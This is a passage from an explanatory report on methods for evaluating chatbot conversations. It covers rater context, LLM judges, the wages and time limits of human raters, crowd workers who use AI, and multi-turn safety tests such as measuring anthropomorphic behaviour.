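Two of the six chatbots that Finch and colleagues first considered could write reasonable single replies but did poorly in whole conversations. In the pilot test, students who talked to them for 30 messages gave them average scores of 1.9 and 1.1 out of 5, and Finch and colleagues dropped both.

### Current chatbots

Nobody appears to have repeated the five-way comparison with human raters and chatbots from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent studies mostly use LLM judges. They suggest that scores for replies and verdicts on conversations can still agree closely when both measure the same thing and the chatbots are very different, but that they agree less well otherwise.

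The closest agreement comes from the mental-health audit described earlier, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. Across 810 simulated conversations, the average risk score of a conversation's turns correlated at 0.87 with the score for the whole conversation. That is far above 0.6, but the design made high agreement likely. Two Claude models gave the two sets of scores and may well share blind spots. The nine chatbots also ranged from almost uniformly safe to broadly concerning, and either method can easily detect differences that large.

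Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Talk*, found much less agreement between ratings of single replies and ratings of whole conversations when the two measured different qualities. They tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in simulated conversations of up to ten exchanges. An LLM judge scored the empathy of each reply and decided at the end whether the chatbot had helped the user reach their goal. The two rankings correlated at only about 0.27 for the set of simulated users that separated the models better. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini came second from last on empathy and third on reaching the goal. *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of chatbots that operate software for the user, reports a similar correlation, 0.23, between dialogue quality and task completion. Low correlations are unsurprising because empathy and usefulness are different qualities.

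Openings remain unrepresentative, though not always in the same direction. Of the 17 models that Gong and colleagues tested, 16 showed less empathy in their first two replies than later on, while GPT-5.5 showed more. Changing the weight of those two replies barely affected the ranking. In *ToolTurns*, every chatbot did better on the user's first request than on either follow-up. An opening excerpt would therefore make most chatbots look less empathetic and more competent than they are.

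*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing whether votes on excerpts can replace a judgement of the whole. Three audio models judged recorded conversations between strangers, mostly about half an hour long. In one method, the model compared snippets from two conversations, and the conversation with more winning snippets won. In the other, it gave each whole conversation a single score. When one conversation had gone very well and the other badly, according to the people in them, the model that did best with snippets picked the right one 77% of the time. It was right 87% of the time when it scored whole conversations, and the other two models also did worse with snippets. However, two of the three strongly favoured whichever conversation came first, which hurts any pairwise method. Always choosing the longer transcript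 would have been right 83% of the time.

Many of these conversations are short. The whole conversations that Smith and colleagues used in 2022 had twelve messages, six of them from the chatbot. The woman in the earlier example gets that many replies in less than a third of an evening. Whole-conversation ratings are largely meant to catch faults such as contradictions and needless repetition. In the longer conversations that Finch and colleagues collected, these faults appeared in about 5% of chatbot replies. If they occur independently at that rate, at least one will appear in 26% of conversations with six chatbot replies and in 54% of those with fifteen.

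## Raters who cannot see the earlier conversation

On the ninth evening, the chatbot in the earlier example writes, "That sounds exhausting. Would it help to talk it over with your sister tonight?" A rater who sees only this reply will probably give it a high mark, because it is kind and points the woman towards another person. But twenty minutes earlier, she had written that her sister repeats everything to her partner. The rater never saw that message, so doesn't know to mark the reply down for suggesting the sister.

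The workers who rated single replies for Smith and colleagues had read the conversation up to that point. Many evaluators show raters much less, because long dialogues are slow and tiring to read. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, measured how this affects the ratings. They took one reply from each of 40 dialogues in which one person wanted a film to watch and another recommended some. The study treats the recommender as the system, although people wrote both sides. Three paid online workers rated each reply after seeing no earlier messages, three, or seven, which Siro and colleagues count as the full conversation so far. The workers judged whether the recommended film was relevant to the user's request and rated the reply's usefulness on a three-point scale. For the usefulness rating, they also saw the user's next message.

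Workers who saw no earlier messages rated more replies as relevant, and more as useful, than workers who saw three or seven. Siro and colleagues think the first group lacked the evidence to mark a reply down. If a user asks for "something else like that", a worker who doesn't know what "that" was can't judge whether the recommendation is similar. Missing context can also make a reply look worse. "The second one, definitely" looks poor on its own but may be a perfect answer to the question before it. But when these workers couldn't tell, they seem mostly to have assumed that the reply was fine.

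The amount of context also affected how well the workers agreed with each other. The table gives the kappas, including those for three shorter substitutes that Siro and colleagues tried afterwards:

| What workers saw besides the current exchange | Kappa, relevance | Kappa, usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three earlier messages | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Seven earlier messages | 0.70 | 0.56 |
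| The user's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A summary by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4's statement of what the user wanted | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Workers' agreement on relevance rose steadily as they were shown more of the earlier messages. Users in these dialogues usually say early on what kind of film they want, and workers who have all read that message can check the recommendation against it.

Agreement on usefulness started higher, because the user's next message shows how they took the reply, but it fell when workers saw the full conversation. Siro and colleagues trace the fall to cases where the next message conflicts with earlier ones. For example, a user might say they have seen *Titanic*, get it recommended anyway, and reply that they will gladly watch it tonight. One worker might rate the recommendation low because it ignores what the user said, while another rates it high because the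 user is pleased. Workers who never saw the first mention don't have this reason to disagree. In such cases the lower kappa reflects a real difficulty that a shorter excerpt would have hidden. The fall could also be due to chance, because with only 40 replies each kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.1.

High agreement among the workers didn't mean they would have given the same labels with more context. When Siro and colleagues compared the labels that the same replies received with no earlier messages and with seven, the relevance labels matched 61% of the time and the usefulness labels only 15%. Random choices among three grades would have matched about a third of the time, so the extra context must have shifted the usefulness labels systematically. An evaluator who had only the labels made without context would have seen a kappa of 0.64 and no sign of this shift. However, the original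 users never rated the replies, so we can't tell which set of labels was closer to their experience.

### LLM judges with less context

LLM judges can be lenient in the same way. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for advice about health and money, and had OpenAI's o3 score the safety of the replies from 1 to 7. When o3 was given only the question and the reply, the average score was about 5 ("safe"). When it was also given a profile of a highly vulnerable user, such as someone isolated, ill and in debt, the same replies averaged about 3 ("somewhat unsafe").

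The profile's effect depended on how vulnerable the user was. For moderately vulnerable people, it lowered the scores for health advice by about a point and left those for financial advice roughly unchanged. For people with few vulnerabilities, the replies scored between 5 and 6 with the profile, so the judge without it had been slightly too strict, if anything. An LLM judge with no information about the user seems to score for an average one, so it is too lenient only when the real user is more vulnerable than average.

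Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge's scores against those of human experts. They had also asked the professionals who wrote the profiles to describe how unsafe advice could hurt each person, which may have made the judge stricter. The direction of the effect is therefore more trustworthy than its size. The missing context was a profile, not earlier messages, although a user might reveal the same facts during a conversation.

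Raters who lack context also seem to pay more attention to style. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had people and LLM judges compare pairs of replies to questions such as "Is coffee good for you?", where the best answer depends on whether the user has high blood pressure. Some raters saw only the question, while others also saw invented follow-up questions and answers that gave details about the user. Raters who saw these details cited surface features such as style 5 to 7 percentage points less often when explaining their choices. Agreement rose by roughly 3 to 10 points among LLM judges and 3 to 5 among people, and in some cases a different model won. Pairwise comparisons cannot show whether raters are lenient, but a rater who doesn't know what the user needs may well choose the better-written reply over the one that suits the user.

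In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), information explaining the user's request made LLM safety judges more accurate on one set of prompts but had no significant effect on another. Irrelevant information made little difference to most judges, so the improvement on the first set probably came from the content of the added text, not its length.

A closer equivalent of the film experiment would have an LLM judge score the same chatbot replies with and without the earlier messages. The mental-health audit described earlier, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, similarly compared scores for single exchanges with scores for whole conversations. The average scores for exchanges closely tracked those for whole conversations, but they would have done so even if the judge had scored every isolated exchange one point too leniently. The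 paper suggests rescoring each reply together with the conversation before it, and notes that this would take many more calls to the judge.

Some researchers hide the history on purpose. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), a study of simulated users in crises such as psychosis and suicidality, used GPT-5-mini to score each reply without the preceding conversation, so that the judge's impression of earlier replies would not influence the score. The judge instead received a description of the user's situation, including the expected outcome. This description should prevent leniency caused by not knowing how ill the user is, but it could also make the judge too harsh, because the chatbot did not have it when writing the reply. A judge without the history also cannot penalise a chatbot for repeating the same reassurance throughout a conversation.

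### Summaries and first requests as substitutes

Evaluators can save reading time while keeping some context by showing raters a shorter version of the conversation. In the film study, the user's first request worked best. A simple program found it by searching the opening messages for phrases like "looking for" and "recommend me". Workers who saw only this message agreed slightly more on both relevance and usefulness than workers who saw seven earlier messages. GPT-4's summaries raised agreement on relevance a little above the level with no context but did not raise agreement on usefulness. Its one-sentence statements of what the user wanted did not improve agreement on either.

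The first request worked well partly because people choosing a film tend to want the same thing throughout the conversation. Siro and colleagues recommend LLM-written context for conversations where the user's wishes change. They also warn that workers who saw the first request often agreed on a label that may not have been the most accurate. These workers also rated more harshly, marking 60% of the replies as not useful, compared with 45% for those who saw a summary.

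Workers complained that the summaries didn't convey the user's emotions. In one summary, the system suggested a film "but the user declined", which could describe a polite refusal or an irritated one. Summaries can also omit facts. Siro and colleagues accepted a summary if it mentioned at least two thirds of the films in the dialogue, and replaced 15 that didn't, so an accepted summary could still omit a film that the recommender was about to suggest again.

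Newer models write better summaries, but the same problem remains. In *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?*, Hayashi and Shin (2026) gave GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Opus 5.5 a user's request and four possible replies, and asked which reply suited the user best. Without any history, both models did no better than guessing. With the full history, which averaged about 157,000 characters, they were right 43% and 54% of the time. With a summary about a twentieth as long, they were right 43% and 50% of the time.

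On average, then, the summaries lost very little. But on the 30 questions in which the user had stated a preference and later asked the assistant to forget it, both judges scored 33 percentage points lower with the summary than with the full history. A summary can keep the preference and drop the request to forget it. In another case, the summary focused on a user's interest in art and left out that the user preferred modern skincare products to traditional remedies. Both judges then chose the wrong reply to a question about wrinkles. A summary of the woman's ninth evening so far could similarly record that she has a sister but omit that the sister repeats everything to her partner.

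When Hayashi and Shin gave the judge only the passage that revealed the relevant preference, instead of the full history, accuracy rose to 59% and 70%. Irrelevant history evidently lowers accuracy, but evaluators can safely remove it only if they know in advance which passage matters.

*Beyond the Final Prompt* (Tannenbaum, 2026) found a similar pattern in chatbots' answers. A small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, answered the last message of 180 real conversations under three conditions: given the full conversation, that message alone, or the message plus a summary of at most 160 words. An LLM judge scored the answers from 0 to 4. Answers to the message alone scored 0.49 points lower than answers based on the full conversation, while answers based on the summary scored only 0.01 lower. Yet 31% of the summary-based answers differed from the full-conversation answers in ways that could change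 what the user did, such as recommending a different product. Some of those differences may be random, because a model can give different answers to the same input and Tannenbaum generated only one answer per condition. Even so, nearly equal average scores do not show that a summary has preserved what matters in each conversation.

### What the participant knows

A rater who has read the whole conversation so far still doesn't know what the user thought of the latest reply. Sometimes the user's next message shows this. *Beyond Turing* (2019) describes an experiment in which people judged a chatbot's reply with and without the message that followed. Without that message, they overestimated the reply about twice as often as they underestimated it. A typical overestimated reply was a correct explanation that turned out not to interest the user.

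LLM judges have trouble here too. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good replies, such as removing a condition from a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. A model then revised each reply twice, once with a simulated user's complaint and once without, and Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. When only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the error, the judge chose it 81% of the time if a small model had written the revisions, but only 55% if a stronger model had. The errors the stronger model missed without the complaint were presumably subtle, and the judge often missed them too.

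With complaints from real users, the figures were 54% and 34%. These are less certain, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues used another LLM check to decide which revisions had fixed the problem. That check agreed well with a human annotator on the planted errors (kappa 0.81) but poorly on the real complaints (0.24).

Background information about a user may not be enough for a rater to predict that user's judgments. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) studied a personalised assistant that searches academic papers and writes reports. Four LLM judges, given information about each user and six worked examples, tried to predict which outputs the user had disliked. They did no better than always guessing the more common answer.

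### Four groups of raters

People who read a conversation might also judge it differently depending on who they are. In *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2024) reused the 400 conversations with four chatbots from their study of specific faults. They compared the ratings of the 46 students who had taken part in the conversations with those of three groups of observers: eight other students, 32 professional annotators, and three chatbot developers who had not worked on any of the four chatbots. Everyone scored conversations from 1 to 5 on eight qualities and made pairwise comparisons.

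Participants and annotators often disagreed about individual conversations. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where, as with kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For overall quality, alpha was 0.23 between participants and annotators, but only 0.29 between two annotators who read the same conversation. Most of the disagreement between participants and annotators may therefore have been the ordinary disagreement between any two people.

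Developers usually care more about which chatbot is better than about individual conversations, so Finch and colleagues used each group's ratings to calculate an effect size for every pair of chatbots. For scores, this is the difference between the two chatbots' averages, measured in standard deviations. If students place one chatbot 0.3 ahead of the other and annotators place it 0.5 ahead, the groups differ by 0.2. It doesn't matter if one group is more generous overall, because adding a point to every chatbot's scores leaves the differences between them unchanged.

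Changing the group of raters affected pairwise comparisons more than scores. For scores, effect sizes rarely differed by more than 0.2 among the groups other than the developers. The developers' effect sizes often differed from the other groups' by more than 0.4, and did so more consistently in pairwise comparisons. Developers tended to see larger differences between chatbots. For example, their grammar scores for the chatbots differed by 1.10 on average, compared with 0.43 to 0.58 for the other groups. A company that has its own engineers rate a chatbot may overestimate how much users will notice an improvement.

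Finch and colleagues recommended scores for this reason, whereas Smith and colleagues favoured pairwise comparisons. The new evidence is not strong enough to settle the matter. Each group made fewer comparisons than it gave scores, with only 72 from the three developers, so chance alone would make the comparisons differ more from group to group.

Observers may be better at judging questions of fact. When scoring whether a chatbot contradicted itself, the participants placed the chatbots only 0.13 apart, while the student observers placed them 0.32 apart and the annotators 0.39. Finch and colleagues suggest that people outside the conversation are less swayed by how it felt. In pairwise comparisons, however, the gaps were much more similar across the three groups, at 0.25 to 0.35.

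### When participants and observers choose different models

In the 2022 study by Lee and colleagues, participants and observers sometimes preferred different models. In one task, 39 people edited summaries of news articles that a language model had drafted. They rated TextDavinci, the larger of two models trained to follow instructions, the most helpful (4.2 out of 5) and changed its drafts the least. TextBabbage, the smaller one, scored 3.4, and people changed its drafts the most. Yet observers who compared the drafts with the articles judged 89% of TextBabbage's to be consistent with the source, against 65% of TextDavinci's. TextBabbage copied much longer stretches of the articles, which makes a draft accurate but apparently not a good starting point for an editor. The observers weren't asked which draft they would rather edit, so the reversal may be due as much to the different questions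 as to the different points of view.

A second reversal, in a task where 32 people wrote metaphors with a model's help, is even weaker. The writers were most satisfied with TextDavinci, while observers gave the highest marks to sentences written with a different model. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Participants can also be wrong about how much a chatbot has helped them. Lee and colleagues had 350 people solve crosswords with one of four models. Users rated TextDavinci significantly more helpful than the other models on all five puzzles, but they got significantly more letters right with it on only one puzzle, and significantly fewer on another. Lee and colleagues suspect that people took its wrong answers for help because they were fluent and confident. An observer with the answer key would have caught this without reading the conversation.

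## What raters are paid and how long they are given

Raters who have an answer key still need time to use it. Many people who grade commercial chatbots work under time limits for modest wages, and both can affect how much of a conversation they read.

One well-documented group of raters grades Google's AI products, including the chatbot Gemini, through GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary. In April 2025 these raters published the results of their own wage survey in the Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter*. Generalist raters earned $16.00 to $19.57 an hour, with an average of $17.47. "Super raters", who usually have a master's degree or a doctorate, earned $20 to $30, with an average of $21.85. Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, reports that both groups do the same kind of work, and that raters from staffing agencies received about two-thirds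 of their colleagues' wages after the agencies deducted their share.

Others in the same trade earn less. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports a median wage of $15 an hour in a survey of 160 American data workers. Two-thirds of the respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% received any pay for waiting. The union circulated the survey on social media and through workers' networks between April and July 2025, so people with complaints were probably more likely to answer. The survey is therefore better evidence that these conditions exist than of how common they are.

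### Five minutes for a task

In that survey, 69% of workers had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of them said it was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% said they at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason, and 33% did so frequently every week. Raters probably skip long tasks more often than short ones, so long conversations probably make up a smaller share of the finished ratings than of the tasks the developer sent out.

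One woman who checks facts for Google through Digitive, a GlobalLogic subcontractor, had five minutes per task and called herself "a factory worker for knowledge". Another Digitive worker recalled a meeting at which the man in charge of Google's rating projects told raters to cut their task times or lose their jobs. Layoffs made such warnings credible. Fraizer reports that hundreds of GlobalLogic's workers lost their jobs in early 2025, and that the number of raters fell from 1,800 in January to about 1,400 in May. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinational companies, cites media reports of firings at GlobalLogic that September.

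Until December 2024, GlobalLogic's raters could skip a prompt if they lacked the expertise to judge the answer. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relies on guidelines seen by TechCrunch, describes new instructions to instead rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but are "a helpful data point" in aggregate.

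As with the therapy excerpts, averaging cannot correct a mistake that most raters share, so Google's point about aggregation is only partly right. If nobody in the group can check a medical answer, most may accept it because it is fluent. Raters may also make the same mistake if they all have five minutes and nobody reaches the end of the conversation.

Employers also set accuracy targets. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic expects its content moderators to be 97% accurate while forbidding them to ask each other too many questions. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about the same target and said the written guidance did not cover the range of AI replies the raters saw. A former worker on the rating platform Outlier said the projects "were subjective but they like to say it is objective". A 97% target makes sense when each task has a verifiable answer, but people disagree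 so often about chatbot replies that a rater can reach it only by predicting what the employer's reviewer will say.

Eidelson (2025), in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*, describes a federal complaint in which the union accused GlobalLogic of banning discussions of wages on its internal forums and firing a team leader who had started one. Google answered that Hitachi was the raters' employer and was responsible for their working conditions, and that Google audits its suppliers against a code of conduct. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer. American regulators have rejected Google's argument in a similar case. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026), the National Labor Relations Board ruled in April 2026 that Google must bargain, as a joint employer, with writers and design analysts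 who work for it through Accenture. Google can still contest the ruling in court.

### What it costs to read a conversation

The cost of reading a conversation is easy to estimate. Assume that a message averages 100 words, that a rater reads 238 words a minute, and that the rater earns $14 an hour. The wage is realistic for the lower end of the trade: *Content Reviewer*, an advertisement for freelance work rating search results, estimates earnings at exactly that, and a rater at the vendor Telus says the company pays $12 to $14. A conversation of $n$ messages then takes

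$$t = \frac{100\,n}{238} \approx 0.42\,n \text{ minutes}$$

and costs about ten cents a message. For the woman in the earlier example, assume that she writes one message for each of the chatbot's twenty, so that an evening has 40 messages and the month has 1,200.

| What the rater reads | Messages | Reading time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short excerpt | 4 | 1.7 minutes | $0.39 |
| A short conversation | 14 | 5.9 minutes | $1.37 |
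| One of the woman's evenings | 40 | 16.8 minutes | $3.92 |
| Her whole month | 1,200 | 8.4 hours | $118 |
| One real user's log | about 20,600 | 144 hours | about $2,000 |

(The last row is the approximate size of one of the logs discussed later, from users who came to harm.)

These figures cover only reading, but raters also have to think, look things up and fill in a form. A detailed form can take several times as long as an overall score, as it did for Finch and colleagues' observers. The developer also pays more than the rater receives, because the vendor and sometimes a staffing agency take a share. Adding a second rater doubles the cost, and adding a third triples it.

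Even so, $2,000 is not much for a large company to spend on finding out how one user came to harm. The expense becomes an obstacle when the company wants to compare many users or versions of a chatbot. An evaluator can buy about 2,550 four-message excerpts, 255 of the woman's evenings, or eight complete months like hers for $1,000. The excerpts give a far larger sample, but they will not show whether she stopped consulting anyone else between the first week and the fourth.

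The longest log is also hard to assign to one person. A rater working 29 paid hours a week, the median among surveyed workers, would need five weeks to read it, and by the end may well have forgotten early details that matter there. Splitting the log among twenty raters avoids this problem, but each of them then reads only an excerpt.

### Why payment per task rewards skimming

A fixed payment per task makes careful reading less rewarding as conversations get longer. A Telus worker described having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. A rater who took ten minutes received pay for five. Suppose that a vendor applies the same rule to conversations and pays $1.17 for each, which is five minutes' work at $14 an hour. A rater who reads everything before answering, and gets the next task at once, earns the following:

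| Messages in the task | Time to read all of it | Hourly pay for reading all of it | Share readable in five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 minutes | $41.65 | 100% |
| 14 | 5.9 minutes | $11.90 | 85% |
| 40 | 16.8 minutes | $4.17 | 30% |
| 1,200 | 8.4 hours | $0.14 | 1% |

A rater who always stops after five minutes earns at least $14 an hour, however long the text is. For one of the woman's evenings, that means reading about 12 of the 40 messages. If the rater picks them at random, they have a 30% chance of seeing a serious fault in a single message, but only about a 9% chance of seeing both messages that contradict each other. Skimming therefore most affects judgements that require the whole conversation. A rater who reads only the first 12 messages misses everything that goes wrong later.

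In practice, people who skim a conversation can still catch an insult or a mention of suicide while missing that the chatbot has reversed its advice. Short tasks may also leave more time for long ones, since a rater who finishes a four-message excerpt early can spend the extra time on the next long conversation, though nothing obliges them to.

Paying by length is fairer because it doesn't penalise careful reading of long conversations. At ten cents a message, a careful rater earns $14 an hour on both excerpts and conversations that last a whole evening. However, this method still rewards skimming. A rater who reads only half of each excerpt or conversation earns $28 an hour, and saves more than eight minutes on a long conversation, compared with less than one on an excerpt.

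Deadlines can add to the problem. On some Outlier projects, a task expired after its maximum time and the worker got nothing. One worker had two hours to provoke an AI system into misbehaving, and received no pay if it did not. This rewards workers for finding failures quickly. They earn nothing for a long, patient test in which the chatbot behaves well, although that result is also useful, and near the deadline they have a reason to call a borderline reply a failure.

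The workers' accounts show that some vendors create these incentives, but not how much accuracy raters lose as transcripts get longer, because the union survey collected workers' opinions and did not check their ratings. More text can also help, as it did when workers in Siro and colleagues' study judged relevance. But those workers saw at most seven earlier messages, and the improvement may not continue to forty messages, let alone 1,200.

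### Raters who ask a chatbot

A worker can also save time by giving the task to a chatbot. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, a dollar each to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated that the task took about four minutes, which works out to $15 an hour. To detect AI use, they trained a classifier on summaries written before ChatGPT and summaries written by ChatGPT. It flagged 33% of the 46 new summaries at a strict threshold and 46% at a looser one. Records of the workers' keystrokes supported the result. At the strict threshold, the classifier flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting. With so few summaries, the true share written with AI could be anywhere from about a fifth to three-fifths.

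In a larger follow-up on Prolific, a platform designed for research, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated that 33% to 35% of 168 workers had used a language model when the instructions didn't mention it (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*). They then randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the task. The estimate was 27.6% with no restriction and 15.9% when workers were directly asked not to use a language model and saw the abstract as an image, which is harder to copy. Asking workers to use their own words had no clear effect. Self-reports were a poor check, since only 11 of the 31 workers whose timing or pasted text indicated AI use admitted to it.

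Later estimates vary widely. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) reports that language models flagged 31% of survey responses from after 2022 as AI-generated. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) found rates from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk in a series of surveys with 250 participants. An evaluator's choice of platform may therefore matter more than any average rate.

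The largest body of evidence suggests that workers' use of AI on Prolific is a fairly small problem overall. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to 712,930 tasks they had submitted on Prolific between December 2022 and February 2026. The researchers could therefore look for AI help directly instead of guessing from the style of an answer. Such help was rare and came mostly from a few workers, but the researchers who had commissioned the tasks routinely approved the AI-assisted submissions. This method misses help from other chatbots, and people who share their histories may be more honest than average. The tasks also came from more than 127,000 studies, many of them presumably quick questionnaires that give workers little reason to cheat.

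Rating a long conversation is more like summarising an abstract than answering a quick questionnaire, because it is laborious for a person and easy for a chatbot. Veselovsky and colleagues chose abstracts partly for these reasons. Chatbot use is also harder to detect in a rating than in a summary, because a choice between "A" and "B" has no writing style to analyse.

AI help doesn't always make the work worse. In Veselovsky and colleagues' Prolific study, summaries that looked AI-written kept 40% of the essential keywords, compared with 31% for those that looked human-written, but they were also more alike. An evaluator who wants correct labels might accept that similarity, though not one who wants to know how a conversation strikes different people, because the answers no longer come from different people.

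Raters who secretly use AI could also make LLM judges look better than they are. Suppose an LLM judge agrees with human raters on 60% of conversations. If 30% of the ratings labeled as human are copies of the same judge's answers, the measured agreement rises to 72% (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 100%). The developer might then replace the human raters with the judge because of that inflated figure.

### Hourly pay, checks, training and LLM judges

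Hourly pay is an alternative to payment per task. A rater paid by the hour has no direct financial reason to stop after 12 messages of a 40-message conversation. But GlobalLogic's raters already earn hourly wages, and the fact-checker at its subcontractor still had five minutes per task. Hourly pay protects careful reading only if the vendor also allows more time for longer conversations. If the vendor sets no time limit, the developer pays for slow work as well as careful work. *Entry Level Super Rater*, another job advertisement, asks applicants to "balance speed with precision", which leaves the rater to work out this difficult trade-off.

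Decent pay does not guarantee attention either. The Mechanical Turk workers who summarised abstracts earned roughly the median wage of American data workers, yet at least a third of their summaries looked AI-written. Because everyone received the same $1 payment, the experiment cannot show whether lower pay would have increased that share.

Attention checks make skimming riskier. An evaluator can insert an obvious fault at a random point in three of the forty-message conversations and see whether the rater reports it. Someone who reads 30% of each will catch all three less than 3% of the time. But a careful rater who spots such faults 95% of the time will still miss at least one in 14% of cases, so requiring raters to catch all three would reject some good ones. Planted faults also tend to be cruder than real ones, so frequent checks may teach raters to scan for out-of-place sentences without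 following the conversation.

Checks aimed at AI have a similar limitation. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test in which 98% of Prolific respondents but only 17% of AI agents passed a check that involved watching a video. This is a good way to exclude fully automated participants, but a person can watch the video and then paste the conversation into a chatbot. Detectors that examine the text are less dependable. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that these detectors easily caught simple AI use, but their performance fell towards chance when an AI agent imitated a particular respondent throughout a survey. Combining clues from the agents' behaviour worked better, although targeted instructions could remove individual clues.

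Making cheating harder doesn't necessarily produce good ratings. Xu and Malkin found that their countermeasures reduced AI use but didn't necessarily improve the data. In the 2023 Prolific experiment, directly asking workers not to use AI even lowered the quality of the summaries that seemed human-written, which kept fewer essential keywords. Some workers who stopped using a chatbot may have put in little effort of their own.

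Another option is to hire fewer people and train them, which can be cheaper than using crowd workers once discarded work is counted. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared crowd workers with local students on deciding whether "they" means one person or several. The crowd workers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers discarded the work of 23 out of 41, mostly because of inattention and poor quality, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. The students cost less, at $68.75, and were right 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for crowd workers who called themselves experts in English. However, the student sample was small, and the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

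A small trained group has drawbacks of its own. Its members may share habits that ordinary users lack, as the chatbot developers in Finch and colleagues' study did when they saw larger differences between chatbots than other raters saw. Each member also has more to read. Three people who divide a thousand evenings like the woman's between them have 93 hours of reading each, and training does not prevent boredom. Nor do vendors always train people well. In the union survey, 36% of workers called their training ineffective, and a Florida fact-checker guessed that poor instructions caused three-quarters of the unusable work. (That is one person's guess, but if it is even half right, clearer instructions would be a cheap improvement.)

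Using LLM judges avoids the problems of fatigue and low wages. An LLM can process every message of an evening's conversation for a few cents, compared with $3.92 for a person. But Hayashi and Shin's experiment showed that a judge given the whole text doesn't necessarily use the right part of it. And if the judge and the chatbot are similar models, the judge may rate mistakes as acceptable because it would have made them too.

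Developers can divide the work, with an LLM judge reading everything and people reading the conversations it flags. This saves a lot of money, but the people never see what the judge missed. To estimate how much it misses, the developer also needs human raters to read a random sample of the unflagged conversations in full. If two people each read 50 months of conversations like the woman's, the wages come to about $11,800 for 840 hours of reading, not including the time they spend deciding what to write on the form.

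## Safety tests of one message and of many

A safety tester with a simulated user and an LLM judge can run thousands of conversations. Chatbots are still easier to compare on tests that send one message and score one reply, because every chatbot receives the same message. In a longer test, the user's second message depends on the chatbot's first reply, so each chatbot has a somewhat different conversation.

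### From a simulated user to a score

Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested four chatbots from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for 14 human-like behaviours. Examples are claiming to have feelings or a body, and telling users that their feelings make sense. The test had five steps:

1. The researchers wrote 120 opening questions, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?", and had Gemini 1.5 Pro adapt each to eight scenarios, from friendship to trip planning. This gave 960 opening messages.
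2. The target model, meaning the chatbot under test, answered the opening message.
3. Another copy of Gemini 1.5 Pro, with instructions about whom it was playing and how such a person writes, read the answer and wrote the user's next message. This continued until the target had replied five times.
4. Three LLM judges from different companies checked each reply for each behaviour. Each judge did so three times, and its most frequent answer counted. (For first-person pronouns, a program simply counted them.)
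5. A behaviour counted as present if at least two judges found it. The score was the percentage of replies that contained it.

Each chatbot wrote 4,800 replies, on which the judges gave 561,600 separate verdicts.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations of up to six turns, with a simulated user whose hidden aim is to make the chatbot fail. The user must also do specific things at certain turns, such as mentioning a deadline at the third. One LLM judge then reads the whole conversation and gives a single verdict. For behaviours that need it, ImpactBench includes a rule for judging chatbots that fail and then correct themselves.

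### Behaviour that first appears later

Ibrahim and colleagues found that, for nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of first appearances came in the second to fifth replies. A test of only the opening replies would have missed those appearances.

This doesn't show that the chatbots became more human-like as they went on. Suppose a behaviour has the same probability $p$ in every reply, independently of the others. Among five-reply conversations that contain it, the share in which it first appears after the opening is

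$$1 - \frac{p}{1-(1-p)^5}$$

With $p = 0.1$ the share is 76%, and it stays above half until $p$ reaches about 0.48. Only two of the 14 behaviours, first-person pronouns and validation of the user's feelings, appeared in more than half of the replies from all four chatbots. A constant rate could therefore produce much the same result.

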